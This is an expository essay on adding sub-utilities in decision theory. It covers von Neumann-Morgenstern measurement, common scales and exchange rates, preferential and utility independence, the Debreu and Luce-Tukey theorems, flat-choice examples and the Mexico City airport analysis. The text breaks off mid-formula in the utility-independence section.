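# Adding sub-utilities: why a utility function with several inputs needs a common scale, and when the sum is consistent

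## What a utility function fixes and what it leaves open

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might end up with, so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe the preferences of people, firms and governments. Nearly all of these agents care about several things at once. A tenant cares about a flat's size, location and rent, and a government choosing an airport site cares about cost, safety and noise. A common way to describe such an agent is to write a separate function, called a sub-utility, for each thing it cares about and then add the sub-utilities.

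A sum of sub-utilities has no meaning until someone has settled how much a unit of one counts relative to a unit of another, and for some agents no choice of units will make a sum work. The reasons depend on what utility numbers measure.

An outcome is a complete description of what the agent may end up with, including a level for every input. An input is anything the utility function depends on, which decision analysts call an "attribute". A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a coin toss that yields a holiday on heads and nothing on tails. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

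### How lotteries give the numbers their meaning

Choices among outcomes that are certain reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer can record the utilities as 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 fit those choices just as well. Wolfgang Schwarz uses this example in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* to explain the view of early twentieth-century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto, who held that utility numbers record only an order of preference. If they were right, expected utility would be useless as a guide to choice, because the gamble with the highest expected utility could depend on which of two equally correct sets of numbers was used.

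Frank Ramsey answered this question in 1926 by looking at what the agent chooses under uncertainty. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Three outcomes are enough to illustrate their method.

Suppose an agent prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to no ice cream. We assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. These two numbers are free choices, like marking the freezing point of water as 0 and its boiling point as 100. Once they are chosen, the agent's preferences determine the number for vanilla. Suppose the agent can have either vanilla for certain or a lottery that yields chocolate with some probability and otherwise nothing. The agent takes the vanilla when the chance of chocolate is 1/2 and the lottery when it is 3/4. At some probability in between, say 5/8,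 the agent is indifferent. The expected utility of that lottery is 5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 0 = 0.625, so vanilla has utility 0.625.

Someone else might have started from the other end, with 0 for no ice cream and 1 for vanilla. The same indifference then gives 1 = 5/8 × u(chocolate), and chocolate comes out at 1.6. Multiplying or shifting the results produces further records of the same agent:

| Record | No ice cream | Vanilla | Chocolate |
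|---|---|---|---|
| Worst = 0, best = 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| None = 0, vanilla = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| First row times 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Third row minus 10 | −10 | −5 | −2 |

In every row of the table, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla. *Utility function*, a reference article on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the same ice-cream example to explain that a utility function describes only such relative intervals.

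Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method succeeds for every agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, and only for those. In plain words: the agent can compare any two lotteries; the comparisons never run in a circle; whenever one thing lies between two others in preference, some lottery between the two is better than it and some lottery is worse; replacing one prize in a lottery with something the agent likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse; and only the final probabilities matter to the agent, however many stages the lottery has. They also proved that any two utility functions u and v for the same agent differ only in unit and zero:

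v(x) = k × u(x) + c, with k greater than 0.

Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant k and adding a constant c is called a positive affine transformation. It does not change any choice between lotteries. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to one, the transformation multiplies every lottery's expected utility by k and adds c, which leaves their ranking the same.

The method looks circular because it finds the agent's utilities by assuming that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Schwarz replies that all indirect measurement works this way (a mercury thermometer relies on an assumption about how mercury expands), and that the assumption has content because the method can fail. It fails for an agent who would rather have vanilla than any lottery between chocolate and nothing, however likely the chocolate. It also fails for people whose preferences are cyclic.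 A LessWrong commenter described one such person, John, who chooses steak over beer, ice cream over steak, and beer over ice cream, so no assignment of numbers fits his preferences.

### Three sums that share a plus sign

People use the phrase "a sum of utilities" for at least three different calculations, and the free choice of unit and zero affects them differently.

Expected utility uses a single utility function and weights the utilities of several outcomes by their probabilities. In the third row of the table, the lottery that matches vanilla has expected utility 5/8 × 8 + 3/8 × 0 = 5. In the fourth row, it has expected utility 5/8 × (−2) + 3/8 × (−10) = −5. Each result equals vanilla's utility in the same row, as it should.

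A different calculation adds the values of one function for two outcomes with no probabilities attached: u(a) + u(b). Doubling a utility is the special case in which a and b are the same. Suppose two observers hold the third and fourth rows of the table, and each doubles the utility of vanilla. The observer with the third row gets 10, which is above chocolate. The observer with the fourth row gets −10, which is level with no ice cream at all. They started from the same preferences and now disagree about everything, because the result depended on where each had put the zero. (Comparing one sum of two utilities with another sum of two utilities is safe, since the shift enters both sides equally. Such a comparison is really one between two fifty-fifty lotteries, with both sides multiplied by two.)

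A tenant or an airport planner needs another kind of sum, which scores a single outcome with two or more functions and adds the scores: u₁(x) + u₂(x). Each function may depend on one input alone, or it may score the whole outcome according to one person, theory or reward signal. Shifting a function's zero doesn't affect how the sum ranks outcomes, but changing the unit of one function and not the others can.

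### The dispute over "degrees utility"

People easily confuse expected utility with the addition of outcomes, as a short dispute on LessWrong shows. *Terminology suggestion*, posted there in May 2013, opens with the complaint that people treat individual utility numbers as meaningful and then add or double them. The post partly blames the word "utils", which makes utility sound like an amount of stuff, measured like metres or kilograms, where the unit is arbitrary but zero means none. It suggests "degrees utility" instead, by analogy with temperature. Ten and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. The post admits that the analogy is imperfect, since temperature does have an absolute zero.

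One commenter objected that "you can add and double utilities", and that adding them is routine, as the plus signs in any treatment of expected utility prove. The poster answered that those formulas add utilities multiplied by probabilities, and that the result is meaningful because the multipliers sum to one. By that test, (x + y)/2 and 2x − y are legitimate utilities, but x + y and 2x are not. The commenter then argued from physics that a probability is a pure number, so a probability times a utility is still a utility, and the formula does add utilities. The poster replied that this would be right if only the unit of utility were a matter of convention, as it is for length. The zero point of utility is also a matter of convention, and checking a formula's units does not detect this.

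The poster was correct on this point, as the ice-cream table shows. The sum u(a) + u(b) cannot measure something about the agent if a shifted copy of u describes the same agent equally well.

The commenter's better argument was that when people talk about the utility of a banana or a medicine, they usually mean the utility of having it minus the utility of going without it. Such differences can be added, and the poster agreed at once. The choice of zero cancels in a difference, as it does with time. Nobody can add three o'clock to four o'clock, but three hours and four hours make seven hours. The commenter and the poster still disagreed about usage. The commenter thought that people normally have differences in mind. The poster had seen too many attempts to add one util to another to believe that, but admitted elsewhere in the thread to having no data.

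Another participant pointed out that, even with the new name, 54 degrees for one agent cannot be compared with 34 for another, which is a problem whenever a planner adds up several people's utilities. Someone else doubted that even the unit and zero were special, since any relabelling that keeps the outcomes in order should do. The reply was that the numbers also have to keep lotteries in order, such as a 40% chance of one cookie and a 60% chance of two cookies but no dollar, and stretching the numbers unevenly would change that order.

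Neither side discussed whether the gains from two goods add up to the gain from having both. Suppose the commenter's banana raises an agent's utility by 2 and the medicine raises it by 3, in the same units. The sum, 5, is well defined, but the gain from having both may be different. For example, it could be less than 5 if the medicine makes bananas taste foul.

*Pinpointing Utility*, an essay on the same forum, illustrates this point with a wizard who turns someone into a whale for a day. Suppose the whale day is 500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day. This means that the person is indifferent between a certain sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of the whale day. If the person is also indifferent between a certain sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of rain, then expected utility implies that a certain sunny day is worth the same as a 1 in 150 chance of the whale day. But it implies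 nothing about the value of a second sandwich, or of a sandwich eaten in the sun. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assigns utilities to whole outcomes and has no rule for calculating the utility of a whole from the utilities of its parts. Adding sub-utilities is such a rule, so it needs a separate justification.

### Why stretching matters and shifting does not

Suppose for now that adding is justified and that the agent's preferences do follow a sum of two sub-utilities, which an analyst has measured separately. Option A scores 3 on the first and 1 on the second, while option B scores 1 on the first and 2 on the second. Each sub-utility's zero and unit are arbitrary, so another analyst could have added 100 to every value of the second sub-utility, or multiplied every value by 10.

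| Second sub-utility | Total for A | Total for B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | A |
| Plus 100 | 3 + 101 = 104 | 1 + 102 = 103 | A |
| Times 10 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 1 + 20 = 21 | B |

Adding 100 raises both totals equally, so A stays ahead by one. Multiplying by 10 reverses the choice. But the multiplied sub-utility still ranks B above A on its own input, 20 to 10 instead of 2 to 1, and ranks lotteries over that input exactly as before. Which row of the table is right depends on how the agent weighs the two inputs against each other, so an analyst can't find out by asking about one input at a time, no matter how many lotteries the questions include.

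The algebra is short. Write the total as

U(x) = w₁ × u₁(x) + w₂ × u₂(x) + … + wₙ × uₙ(x),

where the w's are positive weights. Replace u₁ with u₁ + c. The total rises by w₁ × c, which is the same for every outcome x, and no ranking of outcomes or lotteries changes. Now replace u₁ with k × u₁. The total changes by (k − 1) × w₁ × u₁(x). This amount is larger for outcomes that do well on the first input than for outcomes that do badly, so it can lift one option over another.

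Multiplying u₁ by k has the same effect as multiplying w₁ by k. A weight of 10 on a sub-utility that runs from 0 to 1 is therefore equivalent to a weight of 1 on the same sub-utility rescaled to run from 0 to 10. In a later chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz drops the weights and folds them into the sub-utilities, so that the number for a large flat reflects both how pleasant the size is and how much size matters compared with rent and location. Either way of writing the function is fine, but a stated weight can't be interpreted without the scale, that is, the unit, of the sub-utility it multiplies.

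Each of n sub-utilities has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. The zeros do not affect the agent's choices, because changing one only adds a constant to the total. One unit can also be set freely, because multiplying every sub-utility by the same positive number rescales the total without changing the agent's choices. The other n − 1 units must be fixed relative to that one, and the separate sub-utilities do not determine any of these ratios. An agent with two inputs therefore needs one ratio, and an agent with ten inputs needs nine.

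### The ratio as an exchange rate

Such a ratio works like an exchange rate, which is needed before three pounds and one dollar can be added. Let r be the number of units of the first sub-utility that the agent would give up for one unit of the second. Measured in units of the first, option A is worth 3 + r and option B is worth 1 + 2r. The two are equal when r is 2. A is better when r is lower and B is better when r is higher, because moving from A to B gives up two units of the first sub-utility for one unit of the second.

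The plain sum of 4 against 3 therefore contained an exchange rate of one for one, which nobody had chosen. Analysts make this mistake most easily when they have measured every sub-utility from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, because the sub-utilities then seem to share a scale. But the best level of each input gets a 1 by convention, however much or little the agent cares about that input. Analysts may still treat the ranges as equal, as some normalisation rules do, but doing so is a decision about how much each input matters.

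The exchange rate r doesn't affect the choice between two options when one scores higher on both sub-utilities, because that option has the higher total at any positive r. The rate matters when the agent has to give up some of one thing to get more of another, which is the kind of choice people want a utility function for.

The exchange rate is between units of sub-utility, not necessarily between units of the inputs, because a sub-utility may be curved. *Utility function* gives plausible values for money: 0 for nothing, 1 for $1,000,000, and 1.2 for $2,000,010. Suppose an agent has this sub-utility for money and another for health, and trades them one for one. An operation would raise its health sub-utility by 0.5. If the agent has $2,000,010, the operation is worth $1 million, because paying that much lowers the money sub-utility by only about 0.2. If the agent has just $1 million, the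 operation isn't worth all of it, because paying lowers the money sub-utility by 1. The price the agent will accept depends on its wealth, even though the exchange rate between the two sub-utilities stays the same.

### Two questions for any sum

The first of two questions about adding sub-utilities is whether any sum represents the agent's preferences at all. Suppose a walker wants a pair of boots but has no use for a single one, and the inputs are the left boot and the right boot. Having only the left boot is no better than having neither, so it must contribute nothing to the sum, and the same is true of the right boot. The sum would then make the pair worthless, although the walker wants it, and no ratio between the two sub-utilities can fix this. For other agents, a sum may work within limits. *Pinpointing Utility* suggests that sandwiches and sunshine might add up for a person who is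 not close to being as happy as possible and doesn't mind having the two together. Distinguishing these cases requires a condition on preferences, which is stricter when lotteries are involved than when every outcome is certain.

Once a sum is possible, a single agent's own trade-offs can fix the n − 1 ratios. If the agent says that A and B are equally good, then 3 + r = 1 + 2r, so r = 2. One such judgement for each missing ratio is enough, provided that the agent can make it and means it. The right source for the ratios is less clear when the sub-utilities belong to different people, or to rival moral theories that one person partly believes, because there may be no single agent whose indifference could fix them.

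## Choosing a flat: adding values when nothing is uncertain

A tenant can know the size, location and rent of every flat before choosing one, so the choice involves no lotteries. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this case to ask when it makes sense to add up pros and cons. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger and in the suburbs and costs £600. The tenant gives A +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for rent, a total of −2. B gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so B is the better choice.

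Then the tenant remembers that A has a shorter commute and would allow a later start in the morning. For each of these, the tenant adds a point to A and takes one from B. Now A has 0 and B has −2. The flats haven't changed, but the tenant has counted location three times.

The remedy is to list only inputs that are independent in the tenant's preferences. Checking for logical independence would not have caught the mistake, because a short commute doesn't follow logically from a good location. The inputs also don't need to be statistically independent. Central flats usually cost more than suburban ones, but the tenant can still add the values of location and rent.

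The total here is a value function, which gives each outcome a number so that the tenant prefers the outcome with the higher number. The ice-cream example needed lotteries because choices among outcomes that are certain seemed to reveal only an order. With several inputs, we can also learn from how the tenant trades one input against another.

### Preferential independence

A group of inputs is preferentially independent of the rest if the agent ranks combinations of levels within that group the same way whatever the levels of the other inputs. If this is true of every group, the inputs are mutually preferentially independent.

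A single input often passes this test. Rent does, because the tenant prefers the cheaper of any two flats with the same size and location. (The tenant can still prefer a more expensive flat that is larger, such as 60 m² for £500 over 5 m² for £499.) Pairs of inputs can fail even when each input passes on its own. In an example from Schwarz, someone prefers 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² at the beach when both flats cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. No sum of sub-utilities can produce these preferences, because at either rent, the sub-utility of the rent adds the same amount to both flats and so cannot affect which one ranks higher.

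Parking is a simpler case where adding sub-utilities fails. In a central flat the tenant walks everywhere and doesn't care about parking, but in the suburbs the same tenant needs a car and wants a space for it. The sub-utility of a space would have to be zero in the centre and positive in the suburbs, but a sub-utility can depend only on its own input.

The tenant can sometimes repair a failure of independence by choosing different inputs. If parking and location matter only because they affect how long it takes to reach work and the shops, travel time can replace both. Schwarz suggests that such a failure may show that the listed inputs are not what the agent basically cares about. Looking for more basic inputs often helps, but it can't justify adding in general, because anyone can treat "this size at this rent in this place" as a single input. Independence then holds trivially, and there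 is nothing left to add.

A sub-utility also differs from the value of a piece of news. The tenant might be sorry to learn that the new flat will have 200 m², because a flat that size is probably expensive or far away. The sub-utility of 200 m² is still high, because it measures what the space contributes with location and rent held fixed.

When the values can be added, there are far fewer numbers to specify. Ten yes-or-no inputs combine into 1,024 outcomes, and an arbitrary value function needs a number for each, while an additive one needs only two per input, or 20 in all.

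### Marking off equal units

Suppose the tenant's preferences do follow a sum, and location is measured in minutes of travel to the centre. The tenant can then build the sub-utilities and their common scale together, using only judgements that two flats are equally good.

Start with a step in rent, say between £800 and £720, and keep the travel time fixed. Take a flat of 40 m² at £720. If the rent were £800, how large would the flat have to be to make up for it? Suppose the tenant answers 48 m². With s for the sub-utility of size and r for the sub-utility of rent, this means that

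s(40) + r(£720) = s(48) + r(£800), so s(48) − s(40) = r(£720) − r(£800).

The extra 8 m² is therefore worth as much as the step in rent, and we call that amount one unit. We then repeat the question from 48 m². The tenant finds 48 m² at £720 as good as 58 m² at £800, and 58 m² at £720 as good as 70 m² at £800. Each increase in size makes up for the same step in rent, so each is worth one unit. Measurement theorists call a series of levels like 40, 48, 58 and 70 a standard sequence.

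The step from 40 to 48 m² can now serve to mark off rents. The tenant finds 40 m² at £800 as good as 48 m² at £860, and 40 m² at £600 as good as 48 m² at £720. The same step marks off travel times: at equal rents, 40 m² at 10 minutes is as good as 48 m² at 25 minutes, and 40 m² at 25 minutes is as good as 48 m² at 35 minutes. With the worst level of each input at zero, the results are:

| Sub-utility | Size | Rent | Travel time |
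|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m² | £860 | 35 minutes |
| 1 | 48 m² | £800 | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 58 m² | £720 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 70 m² | £600 | |

Seven judgements have produced values for 48 possible flats. Suppose flat A has 40 m² and is 10 minutes from the centre, giving a total of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while flat B has 58 m² and is 35 minutes away, giving 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. B would still be better at a rent of £720, but the two would tie if its rent rose to £800.

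The sub-utilities are curved. Gaining one unit of utility takes an extra 8 m² when the flat is small and 12 m² when it is larger. It takes a saving of £60 at high rents and £120 at low ones. To place a rent of £760 on the scale, the tenant can start again with a smaller step and mark off finer units.

The table also predicts how the tenant will compare flats they have not yet judged. A flat of 48 m² at £800 and one of 58 m² at £860 both score 2 before travel time is added, so the tenant should find them equally good if their travel times are the same. If the tenant disagrees, these numbers are wrong and no other sum will fit the same answers.

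### The theorems of Debreu and of Luce and Tukey

Gérard Debreu's 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* proves a general theorem about such sums. It covers agents who can compare any two outcomes, whose preferences never run in a circle, and whose preferences are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the inputs can't overturn a strict preference. Each input must vary without gaps, as size and rent do, and at least three inputs must matter to the agent. Under these conditions, an additive value function exists if and only if the inputs are mutually preferentially independent.

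In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theorem for two inputs. Instead of continuity, they used conditions that correspond to the steps of the construction above:

- Solvability: for any outcome and any level of one input, some level of the other input produces an equally good outcome. The tenant can therefore always answer the question "how large would the flat have to be?"
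- The Archimedean condition: no infinite series of equal steps fits between two levels. Enough steps of one unit will therefore pass any given size or rent.
- Double cancellation: a further condition on preferences, which the 3×3 table below illustrates.

Together with complete and non-circular preferences, these conditions guarantee an additive value function. Luce and Tukey called their method "simultaneous conjoint measurement", and their abstract contrasts it with the classical measurement of a single kind of quantity. People can measure length by laying rods end to end, but they can't join floor area and rent that way. Luce (1965) stressed that conjoint measurement doesn't need physical joining because it gets its units from trade-offs. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, later generalised Debreu's topological theorem but argued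 that the algebraic approach, which uses solvability, is better.

Both theorems come with the same uniqueness result. If u₁, …, uₙ are sub-utilities whose sum represents the agent's preferences, and v₁, …, vₙ are others that do so too, then

vᵢ = a × uᵢ + bᵢ for every input i, with a greater than 0.

The constant bᵢ may differ from input to input, but a must be the same for all of them. Someone who multiplies the tenant's values for size by 10, to get 0, 10, 20 and 30, must also multiply the values for rent and travel time by 10. This is the formal meaning of sharing one scale. Measuring each sub-utility separately left n − 1 ratios between their units undetermined, and the tenant's trade-offs determine all of them.

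The result applies only to additive value functions. Cubing every total would keep all the flats in order, with 27 for A and 125 for B, but a cubed total is not a sum of one number per input. Schwarz sees here a possible reply to the economists who held that utility numbers represent only an order. On this reply, if rational preferences are separable, and if a sum is the right way to represent them, then only the unit and the zero are arbitrary. The reply depends on the second condition, because when nothing is uncertain the tenant's choices fit the cubes equally well. Preferring the sum therefore requires a further reason, such as convenience or evidence from lotteries.

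The same information can be written as weights. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, scale each sub-utility from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, with weights that add up to one. The tenant's sub-utilities for size, rent and travel time span 3, 3 and 2 units, so their weights are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. These weights would change if the list included a wider range of rents, which is a problem for scoring methods in which people rate the "importance" of each attribute.

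A common scale also depends on whether a gain in one input can make up for a loss in another. *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, by Gonzales, gives an example in which two inputs each run from 0 to 1, a third can only be 0, 4 or 9, and the value of an outcome is their sum. The first two inputs add at most 2, so they can never offset a change in the third. We could replace 4 and 9 with 40 and 900 without changing the ranking of any two outcomes. Likewise, if no amount of space and no reduction in rent could make up for living in the suburbs, the tenant's choices would show that location matters more than space or rent, but not how much more.

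### Why two inputs need a further condition

Suppose a tenant cares only about size and rent. In the next table, rows a, b and c are three sizes, from small to large, and columns p, q and r are three rents, from high to low. The numbers give the tenant's ranking of the nine flats, from 0 (worst) to 8 (best).

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| c | 4 | 6 | 8 |

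The numbers rise along every row and down every column. The tenant prefers a lower rent at every size and a larger flat at every rent, so each input is preferentially independent of the other. Yet no sum fits the table. Suppose that one did, and write A, B, C, P, Q and R for the sub-utilities of the rows and columns. The tenant ranks (a, q) above (b, p), 2 to 1, and (b, r) above (c, q), 7 to 6. This gives two inequalities:

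A + Q > B + P

B + R > C + Q

Adding the two inequalities gives A + Q + B + R > B + P + C + Q. Cancelling B and Q leaves A + R > C + P, so the tenant should prefer (a, r) to (c, p). But the tenant prefers (c, p), which has rank 4, to (a, r), which has rank 3. Replacing the ranks with other numbers in the same order doesn't remove the contradiction, because the proof used only their order.

The table violates double cancellation. This condition requires that, for any three levels a, b, c of the first input and p, q, r of the second, if (a, q) is at least as good as (b, p) and (b, r) is at least as good as (c, q), then (a, r) is at least as good as (c, p). The name refers to the two terms, b and q, that drop out. The Thomsen condition is the same requirement with "exactly as good as" in all three places.

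Ordinary preferences can fail this condition. Gonzales (1996), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, gives the value function x + y + min(x, y), where min(x, y) is the smaller of the two amounts. It describes someone who always wants more of both goods and also likes to have them in balance. The pairs (4, 4) and (10, 1) are both worth 12, and (14, 1) and (4, 8) are both worth 16. If adding a separate value for each good could represent these preferences, the two ties would imply that (14, 4) and (10, 8) are equally good, but they are worth 22 and 26.

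Debreu's proof is geometric. Put size on one axis and rent on the other, with curves connecting equally good flats, and a sum exists if each axis can be stretched so that all the curves become parallel straight lines. A simple check goes back to the geometers Gerhard Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke. It follows a path from a starting point, moving in turn along lines of equal size, lines of equal rent and the curves. If the stretching is possible, the path closes into a hexagon. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) still relies on this hexagon condition for two inputs, as the weakest sufficient condition known to its authors.

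With three inputs, mutual preferential independence makes the extra condition unnecessary, because the third input can be used to link comparisons between the other two. For example, the tenant's table implies that 48 m² at £800 is as good as 58 m² at £860, though the tenant never compared them. Preferential independence would not guarantee this if size and rent were the only inputs, but it does once travel time is included, as the following steps show.

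1. The tenant accepts 25 minutes of travel instead of 10 in return for growing from 40 to 48 m². Rent makes no difference to trade-offs between size and travel, so this holds at every rent.
2. The same growth makes up for a rise in rent from £720 to £800, and also for a rise from £800 to £860. So the extra 15 minutes is exactly as bad as either rise. Size makes no difference to trade-offs between rent and travel, so this holds at every size.
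3. Growing from 48 to 58 m² makes up for the rise from £720 to £800. Travel makes no difference to trade-offs between size and rent, so this growth also makes up for the extra 15 minutes.
4. Therefore 48 m² at £800 and 10 minutes is as good as 58 m² at £800 and 25 minutes. That flat is in turn as good as 58 m² at £860 and 10 minutes, because the longer journey and the higher rent are equally bad.

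The argument uses the independence of all three pairs, and it needs a travel time that exactly matches the growth from 40 to 48 m². If every flat were either "central" or "suburban", there might be no such match. Gonzales proved that when only two of three inputs vary freely, mutual preferential independence no longer implies the Thomsen condition. The analyst must then test that condition on size and rent. If it holds, and if the tenant can always offset a change of location by a change in size or rent, the sum extends to location. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) reports a counterexample, verified by the proof-checking program Lean, in which the ordering, solvability and Archimedean conditions hold but a condition of the Thomsen type fails.

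Short lists of options are harder to judge, because the tenant may not find any exact ties. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components* gives a four-by-four table in which preferential independence and the Thomsen condition both hold, but the values can't be written as a sum. If they could, three ties in the table would imply a fourth, but the table gives those two outcomes 27 and 30. Fishburn's *Additive measurement* states the full condition for finite sets, which is that no collection of comparisons, however long, may cancel to a contradiction in this way. It also notes that the sub-utilities for a finite set are generally not unique in any simple sense, so several sums with different trade-offs may fit a tenant's ranking of ten flats.

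### Would a sum put everything into the cheapest good?

A common objection to adding values is that it leads to absurd spending. If value is a sum, the argument goes, the agent should buy only the good that yields the most value per pound. But people want some of each thing they care about, so on this argument their values can't be additive.

The argument is sound for a sum that is linear in amounts, where each additional item adds as much as the last. It doesn't apply to additive functions in general. Suppose that someone has £120 to spend on books at £10 and concerts at £20. Compare the sum of the two amounts with the sum of their square roots:

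| Purchase | Books + concerts | √books + √concerts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 books, no concerts | 12 | 3.46 |
| 8 books, 2 concerts | 10 | 4.24 |
| 4 books, 4 concerts | 8 | 4.00 |
| No books, 6 concerts | 6 | 2.45 |

Utility is additive in both columns, so preferences for books don't depend on the number of concerts. The linear buyer spends everything on books. The square-root buyer does best with eight books and two concerts. If this buyer starts with twelve books, giving up two lowers utility by only 0.30 and pays for a first concert, which adds 1.

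The sub-utilities have to curve so that each additional item adds less than the last. With squares instead of square roots, each would add more, and the buyer would again spend everything on one good. The budget also has to be large enough for the curve to matter. Giving £50 to one of several large charities barely changes how much good the next pound does at any of them, so even with curved sub-utilities, a sum usually favours giving the whole £50 to one charity. The objection has some force in cases like this, though this leaves open whether it counts against the sum or against the habit of splitting small donations.

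### Products as sums of logarithms

People who make this objection sometimes propose to multiply amounts instead, so that having none of one good makes the others worthless. For positive amounts, however, a product ranks certain outcomes exactly as a sum of logarithms does, because

ln(x × y) = ln x + ln y,

and the logarithm rises whenever its argument rises. Take the buyer with £120 again. The product of books and concerts is highest at six books and three concerts, where it is 18, and ln 6 + ln 3 is the highest sum of logarithms. If one good matters more, an exponent becomes a weight: x³ × y² ranks outcomes as 3 ln x + 2 ln y does.

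Schwarz sets a version of this as an exercise, in which a person cares only about wealth and height, and their utility is wealth times height. These preferences also have an additive representation. The same choice between a product and a sum arises in physics, where kinetic energy is proportional to mass times the square of speed. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that physicists conventionally write such laws as products, but that sums of logarithms would serve equally well.

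A product of amounts is equivalent to the sum of their logarithms only when every amount is positive and nothing is uncertain. Zero has no logarithm, and a zero amount also violates preferential independence, because someone with no concerts would not care how many books they had, but someone with one concert would. When outcomes are uncertain, the product and the sum can rank lotteries differently, and adding utilities requires the stricter condition of additive independence.

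### Ranking and strength of preference

The tenant's sizes of 40, 48, 58 and 70 m² are equally spaced in the sense that the same step in rent offsets each increase. Preferential independence does not justify concluding that the tenant would find each increase an equally large improvement, which is a claim about strength of preference.

Smith and Dyer illustrate the difference with a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c). Here q is quality of health, from 0 (comparable to death) to 1 (perfect health), l is the number of years, and u(c) depends on consumption. This product satisfies mutual preferential independence, so an additive value function exists for positive amounts. To find its shape, an analyst asks for the level of health halfway between 0.2 and 1. The person thinks about the size of the improvement and says 0.6, which is correct for the product because the product rises in proportion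 to q.

But 0.6 is the wrong midpoint for the sum. Starting from 50 years, this person would give up about 44 years to improve from 0.2 to 0.6, but only 32 to improve from 0.6 to 1. The two sacrifices are equal, at 40 years each, when the midpoint is about 0.447. An analyst who used 0.6, and asked about years and consumption in the same way, would get a sum that ranks some lives wrongly.

The question about improvements is safe only under a stronger condition called difference independence, which means that an improvement in one input is equally large whatever the levels of the other inputs. The person in the example violates this condition, because better health counts for twice as much over 40 years as over 10. Difference independence, mutual preferential independence and a basic consistency requirement together ensure that an additive function represents strength of preference as well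 as order. Smith and Dyer believe that most analysts rely on this without mentioning it. They cite a study for the US Air Force with 134 inputs, in which teams agreed on the shape of each curve before assessing points on it.

Some decision theorists doubt that strength of preference means anything, because no choice between outcomes reveals it. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would respond to a question about it "by asking what it meant". Smith had hoped to avoid the notion by asking what people would pay. If a doctor finds a $100,000 job in Los Angeles as good as a $120,000 job in Ann Arbor, then being in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 more to the doctor, and an analyst can add such amounts to the salary. Dyer replied that this works only if the amount is the same at every salary, which brings back difference independence and also makes value linear in money. The tenant's preferences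 don't meet this condition, because the tenant would pay £60 more a month to move from 40 to 48 m² when the starting rent is £800, but £120 more when it is £600.

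## The Mexico City airport: adding utilities when outcomes are uncertain

In the summer of 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the President how Mexico City's airports should develop over the rest of the century. Three consultants, Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and Richard de Neufville, helped the ministry compare ways of dividing domestic, international and military aircraft among the sites around the city. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Airport Development for Mexico City*, report that the consultants worked a total of 50 days.

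The consultants judged each strategy by six inputs, as Keeney reported in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (1973). The units come from Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*:

| Input | Unit |
|---|---|
| Cost | Millions of pesos |
| Capacity | Aircraft operations per hour |
| Access | Minutes of travel to and from the airport |
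| Safety | People killed or seriously injured per aircraft accident |
| Displacement | People who have to move because of the development |
| Noise | People living with a high noise level |

Nobody could know these numbers in advance, so each strategy was a lottery over six-part outcomes. The Ministry needed a utility function whose expected value would rank the strategies. An additive value function like the tenant's may not work for this, even if it ranks every certain outcome correctly.

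Suppose someone keeps money in two bank accounts and cares only about the total. When nothing is uncertain, the sum of the balances is enough to describe their choices. But suppose their utility is the square root of the total, and a coin toss puts either £100 or nothing into the first account. If the second account is empty, the toss has an expected utility of 5, so it is worth the same to them as £25 for certain. If the second account holds £300, the toss is worth the same as about £48 for certain. Their attitude to a gamble on one account therefore depends on how much is in the other.

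### Utility independence

An input is utility independent of the others if the agent's ranking of lotteries over it doesn't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. To test this for cost, an analyst can ask an official which certain cost would be as good as a coin toss between the lowest and the highest cost, first with few people living under the flight path and then with many. If the answer changes, cost is not utility independent of the other inputs. To show that it is, the answers must stay the same for this toss and for other lotteries over cost, at various levels of all the other inputs.

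Utility independence implies preferential independence, as Keeney (1976) noted in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, because a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with a single prize. The reverse isn't true. In the bank account example, more money in one account is better whatever the other contains, but the value of a gamble on one account depends on the balance of the other.

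The condition has a simple algebraic form. Let x be the level of one input and y the level of the other. If the agent ranks lotteries over x in the same way at every y, then the utility functions for x at different levels of y all represent the same preferences. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, they can differ only in unit and zero:

U(x, y) = f(y) + g(y) × U(x, y₀), with g(y) greater than 0,

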